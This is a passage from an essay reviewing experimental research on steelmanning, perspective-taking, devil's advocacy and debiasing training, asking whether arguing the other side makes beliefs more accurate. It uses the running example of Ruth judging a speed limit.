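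The exercise that Gamba and colleagues gave to 203 American students is closer to a steelman. The issues included abortion law and public health rules, and no student argued an issue on which they were neutral. Students had 25 minutes to prepare a case for their own side or the opposite one, using any resources they liked, and then wrote it as an essay or debated it in an anonymous online chat. To win a bonus, they had to convince a panel of fellow students that their argument was the better one and that they really believed it. Students arguing against their own view therefore needed a strong case that sounded like a real supporter's, which is close to the "complex" charity that Stevens recommends.

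The table shows how far each group moved towards the opposing view or the middle of the scale, in standard deviations. The follow-up took place two to six weeks later.

| | Immediately afterwards | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the opposite side | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Debated for the opposite side | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Wrote for their own side | 0.13 | about −0.05 |
| Debated for their own side | 0.19 | about 0.28 |

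The two approximate figures follow from the differences between groups that Gamba and colleagues report. Their abstract gives 0.51 instead of 0.61 for students who debated the opposite side, but 0.61 fits the rest of their results.

These shifts are much larger than those of the essay writers after five minutes on tuition fees, and they lasted for weeks. Students who wrote for their own side hardly moved. Those who debated for their own side moved slightly towards the other side, perhaps because their partners gave them opposing arguments. Gamba and colleagues had paired students who agreed with each other, so the partners were only pretending to believe these arguments.

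Arguing changed students' minds mainly when they argued against their own view, which seems to support the idea that arguing fills gaps. But the five-point opinion scale could also have contributed to this result. A student who already strongly agreed could not move further in that direction but could move up to four points in the other. With neutral students excluded, even random changes in answers would tend to look like moderation. The students who argued for their own side are a partial check on this, because random changes should have affected them too.

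Gamba and colleagues randomly assigned students to a side, but not to debating or writing, so their results are a weak basis for concluding that writing works better. The 151 debaters took part in autumn 2023 and the 52 writers a year later, so the debaters and writers may have differed in other ways. The writing groups were also small. All the students had said in advance that they were willing to discuss the issue.

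Gamba and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone's opinion became more accurate, and it is hard to see how they could have on an issue such as abortion law. They did check whether people who argued more convincingly changed their minds more, as one might expect if belief follows the strength of the case, but found no sign of this. Students whom the judges considered both persuasive and authentic moved slightly less than the others at first. The comparison is imprecise and combines students on both sides, and what convinces a panel of students may not be true. But it does not support the idea that people were responding to the quality of their arguments.

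### Expecting to argue the other side

The best evidence that arguing the other side can correct a bias comes from an experiment in which participants expected to argue but never did. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked students at Ohio State University whether college education should be general or specialised. He told them that they would soon have to write in favour of one of the two, which he picked arbitrarily. First, he asked them to judge ten short statements, five for each side, as valid or invalid on their objective merits.

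Greenwald scored each student's judgments from −10 (always siding with general education) to 10 (always siding with specialised education). He later gave the same statements to a control group that didn't expect to write anything.

| | Students who preferred general education | Students who preferred specialised education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to argue for their own side | −3.87 | 4.08 | 7.95 |
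| Expected to write nothing | −3.44 | 2.00 | 5.44 |
| Expected to argue for the other side | 0.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |

Students who expected to write nothing favoured the statements they already agreed with. Unlike the debaters, those who expected to argue for the other side accepted about as many statements from one side as from the other. If they had only been collecting material for their essays, they would have favoured the side they were about to defend. Students in a preliminary experiment did lean slightly that way, but Greenwald had told them to consider whether they could use each statement in their essays. He suspected that this had influenced their answers, so he changed the instructions.

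The groups had only 10 to 15 students each, apart from the two control groups, and the difference between the last two rows is only just significant on a lenient test. Greenwald also didn't establish how many of the statements were sound, so accepting equal numbers from both sides isn't necessarily right. Opinions also moved, but mainly among students who preferred general education. Those who expected to argue against it averaged 10.2 on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 7.6 in the control group. Students who preferred specialised education hardly differed from their control group. Greenwald's design couldn't show whether the first group changed their minds because they read the statements fairly or because they had started rehearsing their essays in their heads.

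Timing could explain why this worked but writing the opponent's case did not help the litigants in Babcock and Loewenstein's study. Greenwald's students learned which side they would argue before they saw the statements, while the litigants had already read their file from one side's point of view. Greenwald suspected that this kind of impartiality applies only to new information, not to arguments a person has already learned to dismiss. If he was right, Ruth should decide to argue for the speed limit before she opens the next report on it, since she has probably made up her mind about the ones she has read.

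## Whether people can construct the opposing case on their own

Few of the experiments on self-persuasion checked whether the other side would have recognised the arguments people wrote as its own. Someone who steelmans alone has to guess what informed supporters of a view would say, perhaps by imagining one. Psychologists have tested how accurate such guesses are, and whether imagining an opponent makes people more or less open to the opponent's arguments.

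### Putting oneself in someone else's shoes

Most people expect perspective-taking to help them understand others. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, described some of their experiments to 336 online workers and asked them to predict the results. About 68% thought that people who took another person's perspective would judge that person more accurately than people who got no special instructions. Only 16% thought the perspective-takers would be less accurate.

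In the first 15 experiments, participants saw pictures or short videos of strangers and tried to name the emotion in a face or posture, tell real smiles from fake ones, or decide whether someone was lying. Some first read an instruction to imagine being the person they saw. This group worked more slowly and reported trying harder to adopt the person's perspective, but overall they scored slightly lower than the others (*d* = −0.26). Of 16 comparisons, three showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy and one showed a significant gain.

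Nine further experiments used tasks closer to reconstructing an argument than reading a face is. Participants predicted what a romantic partner, or a stranger they had just met, would think of films, jokes, works of art or opinions, such as that the police should use whatever force is needed to keep order. In one experiment, MBA students played either a manager who expected a promotion or a boss who thought it unlikely. Each pair talked for 20 minutes, then each student guessed what the other believed about the manager's chances. Students who tried to see the meeting from the other person's point of view guessed no better than the rest.

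Across all 25 experiments, perspective-taking slightly reduced accuracy (*d* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.32 to −0.13). Eyal and her colleagues don't know why it sometimes lowered accuracy, and they mainly conclude that it didn't reliably help.

Imagining another person's perspective did make people less likely to assume that others shared their own knowledge. In one task, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who imagined being Vicki gave a lower probability than other participants that she would look in the red container. But correcting this bias helps only when the other person does know or think something different. Spouses tend to have similar opinions, and Eyal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spouses would have predicted each other's opinions better by assuming that they agreed. Ruth could make a similar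 mistake by imagining that supporters of the speed limit don't care about delays, when many of them drive to work too.

These experiments don't show that considering the other side is useless for someone who would otherwise ignore it, because the participants who got no special instructions were also trying to predict what someone else thought. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking could remind a politician of what he already knows about voters before he proposes a policy. It could likewise remind Ruth of something a supporter once told her, but it can't supply anything she has never heard.

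### Asking a partner of ten years

In the last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. They recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any method they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about some or all of the statements, and later converted the spoken answers into ratings.

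| What the predictor did | Average error, in scale points | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any method | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

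Asking helped, unsurprisingly, because the predictors could ask about the very statements on the test. Those who discussed half of the statements improved only on that half. But the statements came from a survey designed to keep them unrelated. Someone's reasons for supporting a policy are usually more closely related, so Ruth may be able to use one good answer to help predict the next.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that people who had asked about every statement were not clearly more confident than people who had only imagined their partner's day, even though they got more than twice as many predictions right. Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, also concludes that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. People may therefore feel that their steelman is faithful to the other side even when it isn't.

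### Passing for the other side

People do much better when they only have to give reasons that are common on the other side. Brand and colleagues ran an Ideological Turing Test with 600 people in Britain who disagreed about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit. Each person gave three reasons their own side might offer and three an opponent might offer. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the arguments, without knowing who had written them.

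Brand and colleagues used two standards to judge whether an argument passed. It met the absolute standard if people who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. It met the relative standard if they rated it at least as high as the average for their own side's arguments, with that average rounded to the nearest point on a seven-point scale.

| Who was imitating the other side | Passed the absolute mark | Passed the relative mark |
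|---|---|---|
| Vegans | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | 71% | 71% |
| Opponents of Covid-19 vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Supporters of Covid-19 vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | 44% | 66% |

By the relative mark, neither side of any dispute understood the other noticeably better. The mark is an average of genuine arguments, so many genuine arguments would also fall below it, and the pass rates are not as poor as they may look. But the mark was sometimes very easy to reach. Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation passed if non-vegans didn't disagree with it.

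The researchers also edited the arguments before anyone rated them, putting them into the first person and removing insults. One writer had described vaccine sceptics as idiots who think they will become magnetic. Raters read an edited version that sounded like a sincere statement by someone who feared becoming magnetic. This editing makes the test a fairer measure of what people know about the other side's reasons, but it hides contempt that a real opponent would notice.

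Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports a similar result from the United States, with 1,648 participants. The researchers randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to write 100 words explaining why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so some were pretending. Readers then tried to tell the pretenders from the real partisans, and both sides proved able to imitate the other convincingly. This test is easier than Caplan's, in which the pretender has to answer questions for an hour, because a writer can fill 100 words with familiar slogans and not have to defend them.

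These results are compatible with those of Eyal and colleagues, because anyone who follows the news can repeat the stock reasons they've heard for and against Brexit without working out what a particular voter thinks. Someone who steelmans alone on a well-known issue can therefore expect to find many of the popular reasons. Neither test shows whether they would find the best ones, because participants weren't asked for those.

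People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with those who disagreed, were also no more likely to pass. On veganism, they were less likely to pass the absolute mark. That may only be because vegans research and discuss veganism more and had the harder task of satisfying non-vegans, who were lukewarm about every argument.

Passing the test was often only weakly linked to a better opinion of opponents. On Brexit, 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, 44% of those who failed by the absolute pass mark disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed. By the relative pass mark, the figures were 56% and 58%.

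Brand and colleagues didn't measure whether those who passed had more accurate beliefs about the issues themselves. The vaccine results suggest that passing is a poor guide to accuracy. Supporters and opponents imitated each other equally well by the relative mark, yet they can't both be right on factual questions such as how often the vaccines cause serious harm.

### Arguing as an opponent with different values

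A faithful imitation of the opposing case can also be less persuasive to the person who produces it. Catapano, Tormala and Rucker found this in three experiments with 2,734 participants in total (*Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion*, 2019).

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 484 people who discussed politics on Reddit and asked them to rate their support for universal health care from 0 to 100. The participants expected to debate the issue with a 22-year-old white man from Ohio, whom the researchers had invented. His political ideology and view on health care were always the opposite of the participant's. Everyone then came up with arguments for the view they rejected, but half first pictured the man's life and feelings, and argued from his standpoint.

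Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) reports that people who only came up with arguments for the opposing view moved 1.52 points towards it, while those who also imagined a man who held that view moved 0.39 points. A repeat of the study with 998 people produced the same pattern.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open*, Catapano says that people were good at writing what the other side might say. She thinks the problem is that these arguments appealed to the opponent's values instead of the writer's own. For example, a conservative looking for reasons to support universal health care might write that untreated illness costs employers money. If she imagines a liberal making the case, she may write that health care is a right, which is closer to what many liberals would say but less likely to persuade her.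 Participants who took the opponent's perspective rated their arguments as less consistent with their own values, though the difference was small (3.27 versus 3.53 on a seven-point scale).

If the clash of values causes the problem, arguing as a like-minded opponent should remove it. The researchers tested this with 1,252 people and a different policy, a universal basic income. People who simply generated arguments moved 5.51 points, while those who argued as someone with a different ideology moved 1.72. A third group, who argued as someone who shared their ideology but disagreed with them about this one policy, moved further than either of the other groups.

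Ruth might therefore be more open to the case for the speed limit if she imagined it coming from another driver who dislikes new rules, rather than from a campaigner who wants fewer cars. But she would learn less about the campaigner's own reasoning. In Stevens's terms, people find egocentric charity more persuasive than emic charity, even though emic charity describes opponents' beliefs more accurately.

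Whether Ruth should want to be more open depends on why she changes her mind. Rucker suggests that people may have changed their minds to reduce conflict with their own political group, which wouldn't make their opinions more accurate. Real disagreement from a like-minded person can be good evidence. If another driver shares Ruth's values and still supports the limit, he may know something about injuries that she doesn't. But an imaginary driver can't know anything she doesn't. And people who changed their minds less after imagining an opponent with different values may have been right, since an argument that depends on values they reject gives them little reason to change their minds about a policy.

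The effects were also small, and on average people still moved slightly towards the view they had argued for. In *Be Mindwise*, Epley makes the stronger claim that taking the other side's perspective can push opponents in a conflict further apart. Consistent with this, Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which negotiators who adopted their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be. The danger seems greatest when people already expect the worst of the person they are imagining.

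### An opponent who will read the essay

Tuller and colleagues (2015) got a more encouraging result from a similar exercise. According to Pacific Standard's *One Way to Weaken Political Polarization*, people who wrote an essay from an opponent's perspective were more likely to move towards the opponent's position when they had met the opponent, at least briefly, and knew that he or she would judge the essay's accuracy. Writing the essay as a purely intellectual exercise wasn't enough to shift their views.

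Catapano's and Tuller's teams had people imagine quite different opponents. Catapano's participants had only a short description of a stranger. His ideology was one of the few things they knew about him, so they had to imagine the rest of his character. Tuller's participants had met an individual, who may have seemed more reasonable than the typical opponent they had in mind. They also had to satisfy someone, and Tuller and colleagues think that this accountability helped people imagine how someone "could, in good faith, hold a view different from theirs".

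People may also soften their position out of politeness when they have just met their opponent and know the opponent will read what they write. Either way, the change in position doesn't show that anyone's view became more accurate. Among the students Gamba and colleagues tested, those who convinced the judges didn't change their minds more than those who didn't.

Having to satisfy a real opponent, as Rapoport's first rule also requires, is still useful because it exposes mistakes that a person working alone can't see.

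### Pretended and sincere dissent

In groups, a person who sincerely disagrees seems to improve other people's thinking more than one who only plays devil's advocate. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested this by keeping the arguments the same and varying only whether the dissenter appeared to mean them.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of these experiments. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two other people agreed with her that it should be low. A third person either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed this dissenter held that opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. In fact, the researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

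In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report that in an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and sincere dissenters, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of further support for the view they already held. In their own experiment, they also measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tried: one whom the group knew to believe the assigned position, one whom it knew to reject it, and one whose real opinion it didn't know.

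The first of these advocates did worse even though she believed what she was arguing, so the role itself may be the problem. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a single challenge to a unanimous majority frees other people to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

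Someone who steelmans in private is both the devil's advocate and the audience, and she always knows that she is playing a role. She might therefore respond as Nemeth's participants did, by thinking of more reasons for her original view. This is a guess, because those participants listened to a devil's advocate rather than acting as one. A lone thinker also isn't under pressure from a majority, so she can't benefit from someone breaking its unanimity.

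Even if a devil's advocate does less good than a sincere dissenter, having one may still be better than having none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than when they relied only on an expert's recommendation. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposite assumptions instead of only criticising the first plan. It assigned each of 25 groups one of the two methods for a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans.

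This fits the finding that litigants gained more from listing the faults in their own case than from writing their opponent's. But the support is weak because the researchers studied only a few groups and looked at plans rather than beliefs. A group can make a better decision without its members' private beliefs becoming more accurate. For example, a devil's advocate might lead a group to vote for caution without changing anyone's opinion.

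### Borrowing the case

A person who doubts she can build the opposing case alone can ask someone who believes it. Besides supplying facts, a supporter can tell Ruth which considerations matter most to him, such as the quieter street that her own steelman left out. Asking may also change her own opinion. In the experiment with couples, partners who had discussed all the statements had more similar opinions afterwards (a correlation of 0.44) than partners in the group that could use any method (0.31). The predictors may have shifted their opinions towards what they heard, though many of the statements concerned tastes, which have no correct answer.

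Asking can also go wrong because, as Eyal and colleagues point out, people may lie or may not know their own minds. The supporter may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with how he formed his opinion. This matters if Ruth wants to understand him, but much less if she wants to know whether the limit works, because the reason may still be good.

Ruth could also look at what the supporter has looked at. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment in which people guessed someone's emotional reactions to a series of pictures. They guessed far more accurately when they saw the pictures than when they watched a video of the person's face, but they overestimated how well they could read the face. Similarly, Ruth may learn more from the report that convinced the supporter than from imagining what kind of person it would convince.

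A reader who seeks out the best advocate of a view avoids judging it by a supporter who argues badly. But the advocate may be convincing even if the view is false, because the reader has picked the most convincing of many writers. The advocate is still worth reading for the evidence they cite, which the reader can check.

An opposing case written by someone else will usually contain more information than one people build themselves, but it may persuade them less, as Janis and King's experiments with improvised speeches suggest. Much of that difference could be bias, since an argument isn't more likely to be true because they thought of it themselves. But people also tend to examine opposing arguments too harshly, as Edwards and Smith found, and writing the case themselves could correct some of that if it makes them less defensive.

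Working with an opponent could help, but contact alone isn't enough, since an hour of competitive debate did not bring Schwardmann's debaters closer together. Before looking at the results, Ruth and a supporter of the limit could agree to count how many of the twenty towns that tried it saw a clear drop in injuries, and each could say what number would change their mind. Neither could then pick out only the towns that suited them.

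She should probably still write her own steelman before consulting anyone, because comparing it with the supporter's case will show her how much she missed. If the supporter's best three reasons are all new to her, she should be much less confident that the other road safety positions she tried and failed to steelman are weak.

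## Whether the skill can be taught and lasts

In almost every experiment so far, a researcher told people to consider the other side, chose the question for them and measured the result soon afterwards. Ruth has no researcher to prompt her. For steelmanning to improve her beliefs reliably, she has to think of it herself, use it on questions she cares about, and keep using it long after she learned how.

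### Thinking of it without a reminder

People can learn to consider the opposite, at least on problems like those they have practised. Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *‘Consider the Opposite’*, tested 132 university students for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and notice evidence that fits what one already believes. One group received no training. The others watched a video on considering the opposite, and most then practised on some problems. Those who practised then received worked solutions, only the correct answers, or no feedback.

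On problems like those they had practised, students who got either kind of feedback did better than those who got none. On problems involving other biases, no group did better than any other, though the tests were not very reliable and may have missed small differences. The result is still discouraging for steelmanning, because the benefit came from feedback, which people rarely get on a steelman. The students' practice problems had correct answers, but Ruth may wait years to find out whether the speed limit works.

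Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) came closer to testing unprompted use. They trained 290 graduate business students with a computer game designed to reduce confirmation bias. In one of their courses, the students had to decide whether to go ahead with a race, in a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told them that the case was a test of the training. Because of the training schedule, some students played the game before the case and others after it. Those who played it first were 29% less likely to choose to race, which was the worse option.

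This is the best evidence that people can apply such training without a reminder, though it is only one study. It also isn't clear that the students learned anything like steelmanning. In their written answers, the trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, whereas someone who steelmans adds arguments for the other side. Also, before they read the case, the students had no reason to want the race to go ahead.

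Zavala and Kuhn (2017), in *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, looked for a similar effect after a writing exercise closer to steelmanning. They gave 60 undergraduates the platforms of two fictional candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Half wrote an argument between two evenly matched television commentators, each supporting a different candidate. The other half wrote an essay on the merits of both candidates. Everyone then wrote a short television script in favour of their preferred candidate.

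| | Wrote an essay first | Wrote a dialogue first |
|---|---|---|
| City problems mentioned in the script | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Candidates' proposals mentioned in the script | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Students who made an unsupported claim in the script | 60% | 20% |
| Students who mostly saw knowledge as a set of certain facts | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The last row comes from an interview about two historians' conflicting accounts of an invented war. Zavala and Kuhn didn't interview the students beforehand, so they can't be sure that writing the dialogue changed anyone's view of knowledge.

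Nobody had told the students to compare the candidates in their scripts, so the habit carried over to a new task, if only for a few minutes. But the scripts measure the quality of the students' writing rather than the quality of their beliefs. Neither candidate was objectively better, so neither choice could be more accurate. The students who had written dialogues also criticised the rival candidate more often, which made their scripts better argued, but people can get better at attacking the other side without judging it more fairly.

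### Questions people care about

Teachers have long used an exercise, often called structured academic controversy, in which pupils argue both sides of real public issues. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) describes how a teacher divides pupils into groups of four and assigns two to each side.

1. Each pair researches its side and prepares the best case it can.
2. Each pair presents its case while the other takes notes.
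3. The pairs argue, looking for weaknesses in each other's evidence and reasoning.
4. They swap sides, and each presents the best case for the position it has just been attacking.
5. All four stop defending a side and write a joint report on the conclusion they think the evidence supports.

The fourth step is very close to steelmanning, and pupils reach it only after hearing the other side's case from people who have prepared it. In the fifth step, they must compare the two cases, which essays arguing for an assigned side usually don't require.

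Johnson and colleagues reviewed the research, much of it their own, and found that pupils who used the method learned more than pupils who worked alone, by 0.87 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.68 over groups that avoided disagreement and 0.40 over groups that held an ordinary debate. The comparison with debate is the most informative because debaters also research a side and hear from opponents. The extra learning therefore probably comes from swapping sides, writing a joint report or not having a judge pick a winner, though the studies don't show which.

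These results concern the accuracy of pupils' beliefs as well as the quality of their arguments, because pupils learned more of the course material. They don't show that pupils reached better conclusions on the disputed question. Johnson and colleagues also report that pupils changed their positions more than those taught in other ways, but they don't show that the new positions were closer to the truth.

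Avery, Levy and Simmons (2014), in *Secondary Students and the Deliberation of Public Issues*, tested whether the method helps pupils with a topic they haven't studied. Teachers led three exercises using the method over six months, on issues such as doctor-assisted suicide and compulsory voting. Afterwards, 297 of their pupils and 238 from comparison classes gave reasons for and against mandatory school uniforms, which about three-quarters of them opposed. Pupils who had done the exercises gave more reasons than the comparison pupils for the side they rejected, and also for their own.

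So the skill seems to carry over to a new topic on which pupils have opinions. But the questionnaire asked for reasons on both sides, so it doesn't show that pupils would think of the other side unprompted. Avery and colleagues also tested this skill only at the end, and the teachers had volunteered for the training, so their pupils may have been better at it from the start.

Pupils' opinions moved closer together on the issues they had discussed. The variance fell from 4.0 to 2.3 in these classes and rose from 3.6 to 3.9 in the comparison classes. Avery and colleagues don't know whether the pupils were responding to good arguments or to pressure to agree. In classes where at least 60% agreed on an issue, girls and pupils who didn't speak English at home were the most likely to move towards the majority. The researchers looked for signs that these pupils disliked conflict more than the others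 and found none.

Getting adults to examine their own view on a divisive issue doesn't necessarily improve their thinking about it. For *Enriching Thinking Through Discourse*, Kuhn, Bruun and Geithner (2024) approached people in parks and outside coffee shops in an American city and asked what should happen to young people brought to the United States illegally as children. In the control groups, an interviewer asked probing questions to help people clarify their own position, and their justifications became simpler and less qualified. Another 70 people first watched two actors present opposing views. Their justifications became richer, especially if the actors talked to each other instead of taking turns giving speeches.

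This supports Mill's preference for hearing from opponents over examining one's opinion alone, although the control groups explained their own view rather than building the opposing one. As with the television scripts, the researchers measured how people justified their positions. A justification that mentions both the law and the fact that children didn't choose to break it is better than one that mentions only the law, but the position it supports may be no more accurate.

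Neither intelligence nor experience of debating reliably stops people from favouring their own side either.

### After the lesson has ended

Short lessons can have effects that last for months. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in which people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a computer game about them for an hour. After each level, one game showed players how biased their decisions had been and gave them more practice. The games and videos recommended several strategies, including considering alternative explanations and evidence against one's view.

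Of the 481 people who completed the laboratory sessions, 388 took another test online 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows how far the four biases most relevant to steelmanning had fallen from their levels before the training, in standard deviations.

| | Game: same day | Game: 8 or 12 weeks later | Video: same day | Video: 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
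| Thinking oneself less biased than others | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Assuming that others think as one does | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The effect of the game faded most, by about half, on two biases. One is confirmation bias, which makes people neglect the opposing case. The other is assuming that others think as they do, which makes people misunderstand that case.

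The study had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. Repeated testing can't explain why the game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, because Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to the game or the video. The game also reduced kinds of confirmation bias it hadn't covered. Yet right after training, people who had watched the video were better than those who had played the game at recognising the biases and telling them apart. So knowing about a bias and avoiding it are different skills, and avoiding it seems to need practice and feedback.

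These results still don't show that people used the strategies in the intervening weeks. Participants received an email asking them to take another test of the same biases, which probably reminded them of the training.

Forecasting tournaments test people for longer and against real events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four tournaments, each lasting about nine months, in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a Russian missile test. Some volunteers, chosen at random, received less than an hour of training. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. It uses the original version of the measure, on which someone who always says 50% scores 0.50 on yes-or-no questions.

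| | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| Year 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| Year 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

In every year, trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones both at the beginning of the tournament and at the end. They also became better calibrated. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2016), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that training reduced overconfidence in these tournaments, though forecasters were only about 3% overconfident overall.

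This is the strongest evidence that a short lesson can make people's beliefs more accurate for months, but the lesson wasn't about steelmanning. By the third year it covered ten principles, including looking up how often similar events had happened before, using statistical models, learning from past mistakes and taking other perspectives into account. Chang and colleagues didn't test the principles separately, so it's unclear how much of the gain, if any, came from considering other perspectives.

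The limited evidence on that principle isn't encouraging. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. They ticked "other perspectives" for only about 8% of their explanations, and those forecasts were less accurate than forecasts made with most other principles. Forecasts based on how often similar events had happened were the most accurate. This is only a correlation, and forecasters may have turned to other perspectives when they were already struggling. Forecasters who reviewed their past mistakes scored even worse, and Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for that result.

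The opinion changes that Gamba and colleagues found also lasted for weeks, but a person's opinion can stay changed even if they never do the exercise again.

### Choosing which beliefs to examine, and when to stop

Someone who has mastered steelmanning still has to choose which beliefs to use it on, and motivated reasoning can influence that choice. Ruth may steelman opposing views about parking and library hours, where she wouldn't mind being wrong, but never about the speed limit. Her worst errors could then go uncorrected, even if every steelman she produces is excellent.

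Take the earlier example of forty beliefs held at 90%, in which steelmanning lowers her confidence to 60% on the twenty of which only twelve are true, and leaves it at 90% on the twenty of which eighteen are true. Suppose she is attached to the first twenty and doesn't mind being wrong about the others. On the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, the results are:

| Beliefs she steelmans | Average Brier score over all forty |
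|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Only those she doesn't mind being wrong about | 0.21 |
| All forty | 0.165 |

Experiments in which the researcher picks the topic may overestimate how much steelmanning helps people who pick their own. A researcher who chose which beliefs Ruth examined could correctly report that steelmanning improves accuracy, but Ruth would gain nothing if she chose only the comfortable ones herself.

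It is plausible that people avoid steelmanning the beliefs that most need it, but no experiment described here let them choose which beliefs to steelman. Related findings make this avoidance more plausible. Avery and colleagues cite research showing that people mostly associate with those who agree with them and actively avoid views that challenge their own. People also tend to think they are less biased than others, which gives them little reason to examine their most biased beliefs. Morewedge and colleagues reduced this tendency for at least two months, but didn't check whether people then examined more of their beliefs.

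There is better evidence that people stop too soon. Nearly all of Perkins's students thought they had enough time to list their arguments, but an interviewer then got many more out of them. Perkins didn't show that they stopped because they liked their conclusion, and they may have run out of ideas.

A view can look stronger than it is if you stop considering reasons as soon as it is ahead. Suppose each reason on some question is equally likely to favour either side. Ruth considers up to three reasons, one at a time, and stops once her own side is ahead. Half the time, the first reason favours her side and she stops. An eighth of the time, the first goes against her but the next two favour her. So she finishes with her side ahead 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if she always considered three.

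If she keeps an honest count, this needn't bias her on average. Her side finishes ahead more often than behind, but it is always ahead by just one reason and is behind by an average of 1.67, so the results balance out. It does harm if she remembers only that her view survived a steelman, because she has arranged for it to survive more often than it should.

Ruth could limit her control over some of these decisions by setting the number of reports to read before she starts and picking the belief to examine at random from a list. In structured academic controversy, the teacher chooses the issue and pupils can't stop until they have argued both sides. Ruth would still have to put the uncomfortable beliefs on her list, so it might be better to let a colleague who disagrees with her choose the belief.
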